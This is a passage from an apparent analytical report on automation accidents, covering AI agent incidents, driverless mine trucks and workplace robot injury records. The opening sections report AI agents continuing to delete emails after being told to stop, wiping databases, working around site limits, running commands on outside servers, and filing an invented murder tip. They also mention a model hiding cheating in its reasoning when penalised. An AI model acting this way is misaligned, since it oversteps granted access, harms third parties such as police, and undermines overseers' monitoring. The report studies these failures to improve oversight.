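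In a February 2026 case, Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, tried an assistant called OpenClaw on a test email account, where it worked properly. After Yue connected it to a real inbox, it began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite commands to stop, according to 24 Kanal's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*.

Other reports describe similar losses with less evidence. In July 2026 SecurityLab, a Russian news site, reported that the model Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. In *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, Mallett (2026) describes the coding tool Cursor wiping a company's database in nine seconds. Mallett wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor. The error matters because a tool's maker and the developer of the model inside it can fix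 different things.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells products to prevent such damage. The total does not measure how often agents fail.

### Anthropic's tests on real websites

Companies seldom publish their own agents' mistakes when no customer has complained. Anthropic did so on October 9, 2026, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which covers actions that Claude models took on real websites during tests and staff use. The models used a software flaw to run commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on a web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

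In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site on July 18. The model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it filled in the site's public tip form with an invented sighting. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic concluded from the session record that the model was probably producing sample content, not trying to deceive anyone.

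The police website's records showed that the tip had been marked as spam, and investigators never received it. Anthropic found the tip on September 28, 72 days after the submission, and told the police on October 7, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had not noticed the tip themselves and, because a spam filter had caught it, had no reason to suspect that an AI company had sent it.

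Anthropic found these cases by reviewing stored transcripts. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* explains that the review started in July with cybersecurity tests that were supposed to have no internet access. It later expanded to tests that used real websites, such as search tasks, and to staff use. The long delay was therefore partly due to Anthropic reviewing the cybersecurity tests first. A monitor that checked submissions as they happened could have caught the tip the same day.

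Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. Many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. In one, a model submitted a real government form after the practice copy became unavailable. The pattern is similar in robot accidents, where an ordinary fault leads a person to intervene dangerously, except that in these cases the agent intervenes.

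Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. An earlier suspension had covered only cybersecurity and some other high-risk tests. The company also ended the process that produced the false tip, dropped some public tests and moved others offline. It announced no change to web access in its customers' products.

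Anthropic tested new monitoring measures on the reported cases, and they blocked every one. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because Anthropic had already studied those cases. Its judgement that the real-world impact was minimal also covers only the cases it has found so far.

### What logs can establish

An agent's log usually contains the instructions and each command with its result, and often the reasoning text the model wrote before acting. Ezell and colleagues recommend that investigators combine logs with documentation of the system and information about its tools. Investigators can then distinguish causes that look identical from outside.

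In the earlier example of the invented firm, if the reasoning text calls the production database the test copy, the agent misidentified its target, and clearer names or separate passwords should help. If the text correctly identifies the database and the agent deleted it anyway, the developer needs to examine the agent's training and the approval rules. If the scaffolding cut off a warning before it reached the model, the fault is in ordinary software.

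In one of Anthropic's form cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before submitting a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. In another, an unreleased model submitted a government form after losing its practice copy. The owner of either website would have seen only an unwanted form, not the reason it was sent.

Investigators can also rerun an agent from a saved point with one detail changed, which they cannot do with a fatal accident. Suppose the agent deletes the wrong database in 30 of 100 reruns when the databases have ambiguous names, and in none of 100 when the names are clear. The names almost certainly mattered, although the true failure rate with clear names could still be as high as about 3%. This method requires the same model version and an accurate copy of the original system, and companies may have kept neither.

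Reasoning text has limits as evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. Logs also cannot show why training produced a tendency. When an OpenAI model became excessively flattering in April 2025, even OpenAI could offer only a tentative explanation.

Outsiders rarely see this evidence. Logs can contain customers' messages, passwords and unpublished code, and a company facing a lawsuit or bad publicity has little reason to share them. The evidence may also be split between the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool and the customer. Ezell and colleagues note that incident databases rely largely on public information and voluntary reports, so they usually lack the records needed to identify causes.

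The loss of detail is clear in the OECD's entry on an earlier Anthropic disclosure, about cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected, and they attacked real systems. The machine-written entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributes the breaches to a malfunction of the AI systems caused by the misconfiguration. It doesn't separate the human error in setting up the test from the models' conduct once connected.

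The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that found four cases, or about one per 120 million transcripts. This is not an accident rate, because in many of those sessions the model may have had no opportunity to reach a real system. Anthropic has since given METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, more access than outside investigators usually get. According to SecurityWeek, METR has wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

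### Speed and recovery

The misconfigured tests resemble the palletiser death in Goseong, where a colleague restarted a robot believing the cell was empty. In both cases, people relied on a barrier or condition that nobody had verified. Safeguards that depend on obedience are weak for both software agents and physical machines. A password without deletion rights is more like a locked power switch, because it doesn't depend on obedience.

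Stopping an agent partway through is much less useful when it works fast. If the 48,218 live files disappeared at a steady rate over 100 seconds, a developer who stopped the agent after 20 seconds would still have lost nearly 10,000. The Cursor case took nine seconds, too little time for most people to finish reading the command. An emergency stop is still worth having for slower work, such as sorting an inbox, but the main protection has to act before the command runs.

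Damage to software can be undone, unlike a worker's death. Lemkin, for example, got a database back. But a backup helps only if the agent cannot delete it and somebody discovers the damage in time. A firm that backs up every night can still lose up to a day of new data. If it keeps each backup for 30 days and takes 72 days to notice a corrupted record, as long as Anthropic took to find the false tip, it may have no clean copy left.

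Backups also cannot undo effects outside the firm's own systems. A company can restore its customer list after an agent deletes it, but it cannot recall an email that a customer has read or recover the hours that police spend investigating a made-up lead.

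## Driverless trucks in mines

There is almost no exposure data for the accidents described so far, so accident rates cannot be calculated from them. Driverless haul trucks are an exception because mines record how many hours their trucks work. The mine-safety regulator in Western Australia, an early centre of the technology, also publishes short summaries of incidents that companies report.

Haul trucks carry ore and waste rock from an excavator to a crusher or dump. One widely used driverless model can carry 290 tonnes. The first commercial driverless fleets started work in Chile and Australia in 2008.

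### How the trucks find their way

An autonomous haulage system relies on a digital map of the mine. Staff survey the roads, dumps and loading areas to make the map, and they define the lanes the trucks may use. ProcessOnline's *Autonomous mine meets safety metrics* (2023) describes how trucks at Roy Hill, an iron ore mine, use traffic-management software and on-board equipment to follow such a map and communicate with other vehicles.

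The traffic software gives each truck a destination and reserves the next stretch of lane for it. No other driverless truck may enter this stretch, which is called the truck's permission line.

People still drive the water carts, graders, bulldozers and light vehicles in the same pit. These vehicles broadcast their positions and have a screen showing nearby trucks and permission lines. The system projects a virtual safety bubble around each one, and a truck brakes if a bubble crosses its path. A vehicle without this equipment needs an escort that has it.

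Lidar and radar on the truck detect objects that are missing from the map, though dust and rain limit what these sensors can detect. The system depends on a radio network, and a truck that loses its connection stops. Staff in a control room assign work, clear trucks to pass obstacles and set lower speed limits when roads are wet.

Engineers can write lanes, permissions and stopping rules as ordinary software, and none of the incidents below is attributed to a learned component. These incidents are better evidence about the risks of removing drivers from a shared workplace than about errors by learned models.

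### Manned vehicles in a truck's path

*Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining* (Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 53 of the Western Australian regulator's summaries of driverless truck incidents from January 2010 to May 2021. In the most common type, with 18 cases, a manned vehicle entered a driverless truck's permission line. Seven of these cases ended in a collision.

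One of the seven happened at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine on a night shift in August 2014. According to WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*, a control room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and loop round to an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had marked it on the ground. A water cart was approaching from the opposite direction, and its driver did not know the truck was about to turn.

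The water cart's driver tried to get out of the driverless truck's way, but the vehicles collided. The truck was travelling at about 40 km/h and could not stop in time after detecting the cart. The regulator also blamed poor procedures for changing roads in the control system. The cart had a screen that showed the truck's path, but its driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going.

Better obstacle detection would have helped only if it had given the truck more time to brake. Marking the intersection would have warned the driver before the turn began. Western Australian mines later introduced software that predicts where manned vehicles are heading, so trucks can slow down earlier.

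More than ten years after this collision, NSW Resources' *Weekly incident summary week ending 4 April 2025* (2025) included it in a list of incidents from around the country. Anyone counting incidents by publication date could easily add it to the 2025 total.

The displays meant to prevent these encounters have contributed to some of them. In one near miss, a driver was zooming out on the display to find a truck's permission line when the truck turned towards the driver's vehicle. In another, the display was between the front seats, so the driver had to look away from the road to use it. A third driver, dazzled by a lighting tower, misread a truck's position on the display's map and stopped three metres from the truck.

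Separating driverless trucks from vehicles with drivers would avoid the problem. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, recommends this where possible. Complete separation is hard because water carts have to wet the roads the trucks use. Some mines now use driverless water carts, which reduce the number of encounters.

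### Wet roads

Ten of the 53 summaries describe trucks losing traction on roads wet from rain or watering. In July 2017 an empty truck was descending a ramp at 47 km/h when its rear wheels lost grip. It braked to 9 km/h while still in its lane, then crossed the edge of its programmed path. This triggered emergency braking, and the truck slid into an earth bank. The initial investigation indicated that the ramp had been overwatered, and engineers concluded that the truck had operated as designed.

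Burgess-Limerick and colleagues question whether emergency braking is the best way for the trucks to respond to a slide. A human driver who notices rain can slow down before losing traction and warn others by radio. The driverless trucks in these incidents relied on traction control and on people to impose lower speed limits.

In March 2019, an empty driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine lost traction in heavy rain and slid into the path of a loaded one. ATN's *WA examining autonomous truck collisions* gives their speeds at impact as about 14 and 27 km/h. Nobody was hurt, because neither truck had anyone in it. BHP told the regulator that it had not applied speed restrictions because the weather changed so suddenly. The regulator issued an improvement notice requiring adequate precautions while it investigated.

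Manned trucks also slide. In September 2023, two slid 101 and 177 metres at Peak Downs, a Queensland coal mine. Australian Mining's *Work at Peak Downs suspended* reports that the state regulator suspended part of the mine's operations after finding that the drivers had less than six months' experience. The summaries don't give operating hours, so they alone cannot show which kind of truck slides more often.

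### Trucks that moved after a network failure

In February 2019 a driverless truck at Fortescue's Christmas Creek iron ore mine reversed into a parked one. According to a news report quoted in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023), the driverless truck had stopped when it lost its connection. When the connection returned, its lidar detected the parked truck and it stayed where it was, but then it reversed.

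Fortescue's chief executive said the collision "was not the result of any failure of the autonomous system". Haight and Burgess-Limerick disagree because some kind of communications error was clearly involved. Neither statement explains why the truck moved after detecting the obstacle. At Jimblebar, trucks sometimes reversed over earth banks after staff overrode a correct detection. Something similar could have happened at Christmas Creek, but there is no direct evidence of this.

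Both trucks were driverless, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick point out that the consequences could have been quite different if an occupied light vehicle had been behind the reversing truck.

WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2021) describes a near miss at a Western Australian mine in December 2019. A trailer that provided wireless coverage failed, and two driverless trucks stopped. Staff sent two workers to drive the trucks away manually, but both trucks moved forward as the workers were boarding.

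AMSJ's *Near miss following unplanned movement of autonomous haul trucks* reports that the trucks had stopped because nearby vehicles had lost their connection, and the safety bubbles around those vehicles were holding the trucks in place. The trucks themselves had stayed connected. Staff then deactivated the disconnected vehicles in the control system. When the last vehicle and its bubble disappeared from the system, the trucks resumed their previous orders. Each sounded its horn twice and set off. One worker got into the cab and took control, while the other moved out of the way.

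The trucks were in "exception mode", a stop that ends automatically when its cause disappears. It is safe to approach a truck only when it is suspended. Lights on the trucks indicated the mode, but the workers did not notice them. The regulator suggested that earlier network problems might have made the workers less alert to the danger. Requiring a manual restart would have protected them much better, as it would have with the driverless forklift in Washington State.

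Recovering a stopped truck can also endanger other traffic. In October 2018 a worker restarted a driverless truck that had stopped on a ramp and drove it manually into a lane that other trucks were using to pass. The truck's equipment had not yet started broadcasting its position, and nothing in the cab indicated this. A driverless truck coming up behind could not stop in time. Every component had worked as intended, so a safety analysis limited to component failures could have missed this accident.

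### Over-trust and overloaded controllers

In January 2018 a light vehicle crossed an intersection in front of a turning driverless truck, passing within 10 metres of it. The truck braked to a stop. The driver of the light vehicle did not stop or report the event, and the mine learned of it from the truck's recordings.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues find it hard to believe that the driver failed to notice a haul truck at that distance. They think the driver more likely trusted the truck to stop, much as people come to over-trust reliable automation in laboratory tests. This is an inference, since the summary does not give the driver's reasons. Either way, there is a danger, because the same truck might not have been able to stop on a wet road.

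Removing drivers also moves some of their work to the control room. One controller told Pascoe, a researcher who has worked in the industry, that 40 drivers could previously think for themselves, but that one controller now looked after about 25 trucks, together with a colleague who planned their work. Chirgwin, who observed several control rooms, saw controllers work for up to six hours, and sometimes a whole shift, without a break. A shortage of trained controllers increases the workload, which leads to burnout and makes the shortage worse.

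Controllers may also be hundreds of kilometres from the mine. They cannot feel a slippery road, so they depend on people in the pit to report it, while also answering radio and telephone calls and handling requests to enter the site. A speed restriction could therefore come too late, but these accounts do not show how often workload has caused an accident.

A collision at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales in May 2019 shows how divided attention can contribute to accidents. A trainee was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote workstation. While the trainee was looking for a fault on one, another reversed into an excavator with an operator inside. The bulldozer kept pushing towards its programmed coordinates and hit the excavator several times over about 14 seconds before it stopped.

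The workstation's main screen showed the bulldozer the trainee had selected, and the others appeared only in small side panels. The mine's rules barred manned machines from entering a bulldozer's active work area, but no collision-avoidance system was operating. The excavator's operator was unhurt.

### Two very different measures of improvement

*From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection* (Pascoe, McGough and Jansz, 2022) is the best public comparison of manned and driverless trucks. It covers 998 haul truck incidents from one mine's records for the financial years 2014 to 2018, while the mine was changing from manned to driverless trucks. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as Jimblebar.

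Driverless trucks had 866 incidents per million hours driven, 11% fewer than the 968 for manned trucks. Yet both Haight and Burgess-Limerick and the University of Queensland review cite the same paper as showing that the incident rate fell by more than 90%.

The 11% figure is a comparison between the two kinds of truck over the whole period. The decline of more than 90% is for the whole site, with both kinds of truck combined, from the first year to the last. The site's rate fell 91%, from 589 incidents per million hours in 2014 to 51 in 2018.

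If each kind of truck had kept its average rate throughout, replacing every manned truck with a driverless one would have reduced the site's rate by 11%. Most of the 91% reduction must therefore come from changes over time within one or both fleets. Better software, better roads, more experienced staff or less complete reporting could each explain part of it.

The timing of the decline makes the larger figure harder to interpret. The site's rate rose to 858 in 2015, then fell to 724 in 2016 and 540 in 2017. After three years of automation it was only 8% below its starting point, and almost the entire decline happened in the final year, when the rate dropped by 91%. Pascoe and colleagues attribute the decline to fewer incidents and more truck hours, and credit automation with removing people from hazards, but that does not explain why the rate fell so much in a single year.

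The paper's figures are also inconsistent. It gives an overall rate of 921 incidents per million hours, but the rate for several years combined can't be higher than the highest yearly rate, which is 858. Its rates for the two kinds of truck imply about 585,000 manned hours and 499,000 driverless hours, or 1.08 million in total. Even at the highest yearly rate, 998 incidents would take 1.16 million hours. The yearly rates must therefore use more hours or fewer incidents than the comparison between trucks. Until this is resolved, the decline of more than 90% is a poor measure of how much safer driverless trucks are.

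The 11% difference is uncertain too. If the incidents were independent, the 95% confidence interval would range from 21% fewer incidents for driverless trucks to 1% more. Incidents in the same rainstorm are not independent, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

Recording practices could bias the comparison in either direction. The researchers first searched the mine's database for health and safety incidents, but found that staff had filed many driverless incidents under financial loss. That search alone would have made the driverless trucks look better than they were. On the other hand, a driverless truck has a lane with exact boundaries, so the system can detect when it strays outside them. A human driver who drifted just as far would probably not appear in the records.

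### Different hazards, not just fewer

The rates for individual kinds of incident differ much more than the total rates do. The table gives the counts from Pascoe and colleagues, with approximate rates per million hours in brackets, calculated from the hours implied by their comparison.

| Kind of incident | Manned trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Injury to a driver or technician | 136 (233) | 3 (6) |
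| Contact with another machine | 135 (231) | 32 (64) |
| Truck failed to give way to another truck | 74 (127) | 0 |
| Slide, or departure from the assigned lane | 20 (34) | 190 (381) |
| System detected a possible collision course | No such category | 135 (271) |

The injury rate was about 97% lower for driverless trucks than for trucks with drivers, which is far stronger evidence of a benefit than the 11% difference in all incidents. Back, shoulder and neck injuries were common among drivers, who sat for long periods, travelled over rough roads and were jolted when an excavator dropped rock into the truck. Removing the driver eliminates these injuries even if the truck drives no better.

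All three injuries involving driverless trucks happened during service work. One technician hurt a shoulder lifting a fuel hose, another was injured when a truck's retarder, a kind of brake, engaged suddenly during a test, and a third put a hand into a lidar sensor that was spinning but looked still. These numbers are weak evidence about deaths, because removing the driver prevents back injuries in the cab but does not protect people in a light vehicle that a truck hits.

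The last two rows account for three quarters of the driverless incidents. Some were serious skids, while others may have been small departures or successful warnings that would have gone unrecorded with a human driver. The lane departures also had new causes. A truck could brake hard enough to leave its lane if it lost its connection or suddenly detected an object on the road, and the trucks could not distinguish tumbleweed from a road divider.

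The main hazard for manned trucks was a driver's lack of awareness, which contributed to 25% of their incidents. The main hazard for driverless trucks was road conditions, which contributed to 27% of theirs. Machines that clean up around the excavator were a hazard in 3 manned incidents and 66 driverless ones. The traffic software could switch a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, surprising a bulldozer driver who was not watching the screen.

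These results come from one mine and an early period of automation, and the researchers had to classify many incidents from brief descriptions. The results do not measure how trucks with newer software perform, but they show why a single total can mislead, since it counts a strained back and a lane departure equally even though the harms are very different.

### What mining companies report

Company figures are more favourable. Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 collision near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manned ones. BHP said Jimblebar had 75% fewer collision incidents than its mines without autonomous trucks. AMSJ's *Employer rolls out driverless trucks to ‘eliminate’ fatalities* quotes BHP's chief technical officer, Laura Tyler, as saying that potentially fatal vehicle near misses had fallen by 90% at its Jimblebar and Newman mines.

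The Jimblebar paper's rate of 866 for driverless trucks is about 3,200 times Rio Tinto's 0.27. A difference in danger is very unlikely to explain a gap this large, because the two sources counted different events. Rio Tinto counted only near misses involving collisions, while Pascoe and colleagues included lane departures, damage and delays. Manned and driverless trucks should therefore be compared only within each source.

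Most of Rio Tinto's autonomous sites are in Australia, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick warn that they may differ systematically from its sites elsewhere in more than automation. BHP's percentages are quoted without the counts and hours needed to check them. The companies also have an interest in presenting an expensive technology as a success. Their figures and the lower rate of contact between machines at Jimblebar suggest that driverless trucks have fewer collisions, but how many fewer is uncertain.

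### Deaths, and a growing fleet

Neither university review reports a death caused by a driverless haul truck. This is only weak evidence that driverless trucks are safer, because deaths involving haul trucks are rare enough that a few years can pass without one by chance. Western Australia had five fatal haul truck incidents between 2000 and 2012, when nearly all its trucks had drivers. At that rate, any three-year period would have about a 30% chance of passing without a fatal incident.

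US records are also inconclusive. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 reports of injuries and near misses at US mines from 2010 to 2020 and found none involving automated mining equipment, possibly because US mines had so little of it. Vehicles and other haulage equipment remain a major cause of death in mining. According to official figures in KGUN 9's *U.S. Department of Labor reports fatality at Morenci mine*, they accounted for 13 of 33 US mining deaths in 2025, but this category also includes locomotives, loaders and other machines.

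In July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at Peak Downs, killing one worker and critically injuring another. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed* (2026) does not mention whether the truck had a driver. The death therefore should not count against either kind of truck, but it leaves uncertain whether there have been any driverless truck deaths since 2021.

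The Western Australian summaries in the review end in May 2021, and the worldwide fleet has grown rapidly since. About 1,070 autonomous haul trucks were operating in 2022, 706 of them in Australia, and forecasters expected more than 1,800 by the end of 2025. Suppliers now report much higher figures. Canadian Mining Journal reported in April 2026 that Komatsu had commissioned its 1,000th driverless truck in the largest size class. In July 2026, EACON's *Autonomous Retrofitted HD1500 Fleet Begins Day-Shift Autonomous Operations in Western Australia* (2026) put the company's total at more than 2,500 trucks and 120 million kilometres.

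Together these two suppliers account for more than 3,500 trucks, although their totals may include some that no longer operate, and other suppliers add more. Roy Hill finished converting all 78 of its trucks in late 2025, and MINE reports that more than 90% of Rio Tinto's trucks in the Pilbara, Western Australia's main iron ore region, are now autonomous. EACON's announcement gives the distance its trucks have driven but not the number of collisions or injuries, so it can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

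## Robot injuries in official records and insurance claims

Injury records from factories and warehouses seldom include how long robots were running, whereas mines record operating time for their trucks. Regulators and insurers keep these injury records for their own purposes, and most have no field for whether a robot was involved. Researchers in the United States have therefore looked for robot accidents by searching the written descriptions in three large collections of records, which cover deaths, severe injuries and compensation claims.

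### Why the count of deaths went from 61 to 41

When NIOSH announced its robotics research centre in 2017, it put the number of robot-related deaths at US workplaces between 1992 and 2015 at 61. Six years later Layne, also of NIOSH, counted 41 for 1992 to 2017. The later count is 20 deaths lower even though it covers two more years, so the difference cannot be a trend in accidents.

Both figures come from the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and government files. ISHN's *OSHA in the age of robotics* attributes the 61 to keyword searches of this census. Layne also searched for keywords, but then read each description and kept only cases in which a robot contributed to the death. Some descriptions mentioned a robot only because the worker's usual job involved one.

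This manual check is the most likely reason for the lower number, though this is an inference because Layne does not mention the earlier figure. The two searches may also have used different keywords or definitions of a robot. Keyword matches can be misleading. A search for "robot" in OSHA's *Accident Search Results* returns a report of a worker crushed by a robot arm in 2024, but also an entry titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes".

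NIOSH has since adopted the lower figure of 41 deaths in 26 years. *Robotics research in other industries* (Carr, 2023) uses it to support the statement that traditional robots have a good safety record. The figure works out to about 1.6 deaths a year, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2023* (2024) counts 5,283 work deaths of all kinds. But most people never work near a robot, so a small total does not show that the risk is low for those who do.

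The true number of deaths is probably higher than 41. Layne suspects that the search missed some, because it did not include words such as "manipulator" and because some descriptions were too brief. Of the 41 descriptions, 36 contained the word "robot". If an official had written only "automatic press", the search would not have found the case.

Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13. With numbers this small, the underlying rate could have fallen by about a third or doubled. Recorded deaths during maintenance rose from 8 to 16, but some of the earlier deaths may well have happened during maintenance that nobody wrote down. Descriptions became more detailed over time, with the type of robot included in 53% of the earlier cases and 91% of the later ones, partly because the census greatly expanded the space for text in 2011.

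### Severe injuries and the 24-hour rule

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of the accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly fractures to the legs and feet. The paper recommends guards, along with collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot, because a system designed to detect a whole person may miss fingers in a gripper.

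Since January 2015, OSHA has required employers to report within 24 hours any work-related amputation, loss of an eye or admission to hospital. An admission counts only if it happens within 24 hours of the accident, according to OSHA's summary of the first seven years, *Severe Injury Report*. If a warehouse robot hits someone on Monday and the injury worsens until they are admitted on Wednesday, the employer does not have to report it. A broken foot doesn't count either if an emergency department treats it and sends the worker home. The data also exclude deaths, according to AIHA's *OSHA Releases Severe Occupational Injury Report Statistics for 2024* (2026).

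The largest gap in the federal severe injury reports is geographical. They exclude private companies in the 22 states and territories that run their own safety regulators for those companies, and cover only about half of US workers. One of the excluded states is Michigan, a centre of car manufacturing. In Layne's study, Michigan and Ohio had the most robot deaths, with six each.

Even where the rule applies, OSHA considers severe injuries "significantly underreported", and nobody knows how the shortfall varies between industries or over time. The seven-year summary lists no lost eyes, although the rule covers them. OSHA later reviewed the reports back to 2016 and added the eye losses to the collection. Since a category named in the rule was missing for years, robot injuries could be missing too, because the rule does not mention robots.

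The 77 robot accidents amount to roughly one in a thousand of the 70,206 reports OSHA received between 2015 and 2021. Of those reports, 12,930 were about people caught in running machinery. OSHA inspected only about a third of the workplaces concerned. For the rest, the description depends largely on what the employer chose to write, and Sanders and colleagues call for more detailed and structured accounts.

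Mobile robots caused 30% of the accidents in the severe injury reports, compared with 17% of the deaths in Layne's study and 6% of the insurance claims in Ohio. The difference could reflect the growing number of mobile robots, since the severe injury reports are the most recent of the three sources. A blow from a heavy vehicle may also be more likely than other robot injuries to put someone in hospital, so the figures do not show that mobile robots have become more dangerous.

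### What counts as a robot claim in Ohio

Workers' compensation is insurance that pays for medical care and lost wages after an injury at work. Ohio's state-run insurer covers about two thirds of the state's workers. Suresh and colleagues searched its claims from 2001 to 2020 for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "teach pendant", along with misspellings such as "robto", and found 2,399 candidate claims.

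Three reviewers independently read each description and graded it on a five-point scale from "definitely robot-related" to "definitely not robot-related". They accepted a claim if all three put it in the top two grades, and settled uncertain ones by discussion. They kept 1,076 claims, or 45%. This low share makes it more plausible that a manual check could have removed 20 or more deaths from the earlier NIOSH count.

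Most of the injuries were minor. About 85% of the claims involved no more than a week off work, and the median cost was $532. Six workers with permanent total disability accounted for about half of the $8.3 million total, so a trend in costs would depend heavily on a few severe cases.

The "robot-related" claims also cover much more than workers being hit by robots. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as straining a back while lifting robot parts or loading a machine. The robot had no power in 202 claims, and reviewers could confirm that it had power in only 522. By contrast, 32 of the 41 deaths Layne counted happened when a robot moving under its own power made contact with the worker.

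| Source | Robot cases | Average per year | What gets an event into the records | Who is largely missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne, US, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | 1.6 | A fatal injury at work | Cases with vague descriptions |
| Sanders and colleagues, part of the US, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | 10 | Amputation, eye loss or prompt hospital admission | Private companies in states with their own regulator |
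| Suresh and colleagues, Ohio, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | 54 | A claim to the state insurer | Large companies that insure themselves |

Ohio's records contain more than five times as many robot injury cases a year as the severe injury reports do for half the country. Minor injuries account for most of the difference, since only about eight of the Ohio claims each year involve more than a week off work.

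The lack of claims from large companies outside the state fund may explain why the Ohio data include only one death in 20 years. Layne found six deaths in the state between 1992 and 2017, about four of them after 2000 if they were evenly spread. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance. But at least 29 of the 41 deaths in Layne's full count occurred at employers with more than 100 staff.

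### Why Ohio's claims fell

Between 2001 and 2020, insurance claims for robot injuries in Ohio fell by 51%, and those in manufacturing fell by 66%, from 68 to 23. The yearly total varied widely, from 29 to 90, but the decline over the whole period was statistically significant.

Nearly all of the decline was in manufacturing. The total for 2001 was between 74, the number of claims in manufacturing and services alone, and 90, the highest total for any year. A 51% fall from that total is a drop of 38 to 46 claims, and claims in manufacturing fell by 45.

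Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards and technology reduced injuries. They cite standards published in 2006 and 2011, and later ones for collaborative applications published in 2012 and 2016. These standards could plausibly have reduced injuries because they require designers and employers to assess hazards before a robot starts work. Claims with more than a week off work fell by 61%, compared with 48% for minor claims. If workers had only become less likely to file claims, minor claims would probably have fallen faster.

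However, that last piece of evidence is weak. Eight serious claims a year are too few to give a precise percentage, and an employer can turn a serious claim into a minor one by bringing the injured worker back on light duties within a week.

More importantly, the standards were only one of many things that changed over the 20 years. Recorded injuries of all kinds fell in US workplaces during this period. The study does not compare robot claims with claims for presses, saws and other factory machines that the robot standards do not cover, which would be a better test. If claims for those machines also halved, the standards would explain little of the decline in robot claims.

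Falling employment probably also reduced the number of claims. Ohio lost a large share of its factory jobs in the 2000s, and fewer workers would file fewer claims even if each faced the same risk. A 30% fall in employment, for example, would reduce 68 claims to about 48. Suresh and colleagues could not calculate injury rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all the companies.

The last year of the study, 2020, was also the first year of the pandemic, which probably exaggerated the decline in robot claims but did not cause it. Severe injury reports from Ohio fell 19%, from 846 in 2019 to 682 in 2020, according to OSHA. If the pandemic reduced robot claims in manufacturing by the same proportion, there would otherwise have been about 28 instead of 23, which is still 58% below the 2001 figure. Total claims had also been lower in an earlier year, when there were 29, compared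 with 31 in manufacturing and services alone in 2020.

With both adjustments, the expected number for 2020 would be about 48 and the actual number about 28, or roughly 40% lower. This is only an illustration because it depends on the assumed job losses, but even moderate changes in employment and a bad final year could explain a good part of the decline.

The effect of insurance changes is harder to judge because the study does not report how many companies joined or left the state fund. Companies can leave and insure themselves if they prove they are financially stable, and most very large employers do. Makers of motor vehicles filed 36% of the manufacturing claims. If plants that together file ten robot claims a year switched to self-insurance, the annual count would drop by ten even if the number of injuries stayed the same. Companies joining the fund would have the opposite effect, so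 these changes could have moved the trend in either direction.

The use of temporary workers might also have shifted some claims from manufacturing to services. When an agency worker is hurt in a factory, the claim is counted under services because the agency is the employer. At least 98 of the 158 service claims were of this kind. But service claims rose only from 6 to 8 a year, so this can explain very little of the 45-claim drop in manufacturing.

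The wording of descriptions may have changed too. Someone who wrote "robot" in 2001, when the machine was a novelty at many plants, might have written "the cell" or a brand name in 2020. People could also have used "robot" more often if the word became more familiar. Researchers could check this by reading a random sample of machinery claims that matched no keyword, from both early and late years, and counting how many involved robots.

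The decline in recorded claims is well established, and safer robots may have contributed to it. But the 51% figure does not measure how much safer they became. It could overstate or understate any improvement, because a growing number of robots would tend to push claims up, and the Ohio records do not include how many robots the companies had.

### Were they really collaborative robots?

Suresh and colleagues class 815 of the claims, or 76%, as collaborative. The label depends on the robot's job, such as welding or material handling, so it does not necessarily mean a light arm designed to work beside people without a fence.

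Conventional robots have done those jobs for decades. Layne notes that early robots in car plants included spot welders and material-handling machines, mainly inside cages. Welding and related trades are also the largest occupational group in the Ohio data, with 123 claims. Under this rule, a heavy welding arm behind a fence could count as collaborative.

The study's figures on cages add to the doubt. It describes most claims as involving a shared workspace, but reviewers could confirm the absence of a cage in only 336 of the 1,076 claims. Even if all 336 were among the 815 collaborative claims, reviewers could not confirm the absence of a cage in at least 479 collaborative claims (59%), mostly because the descriptions did not mention one.

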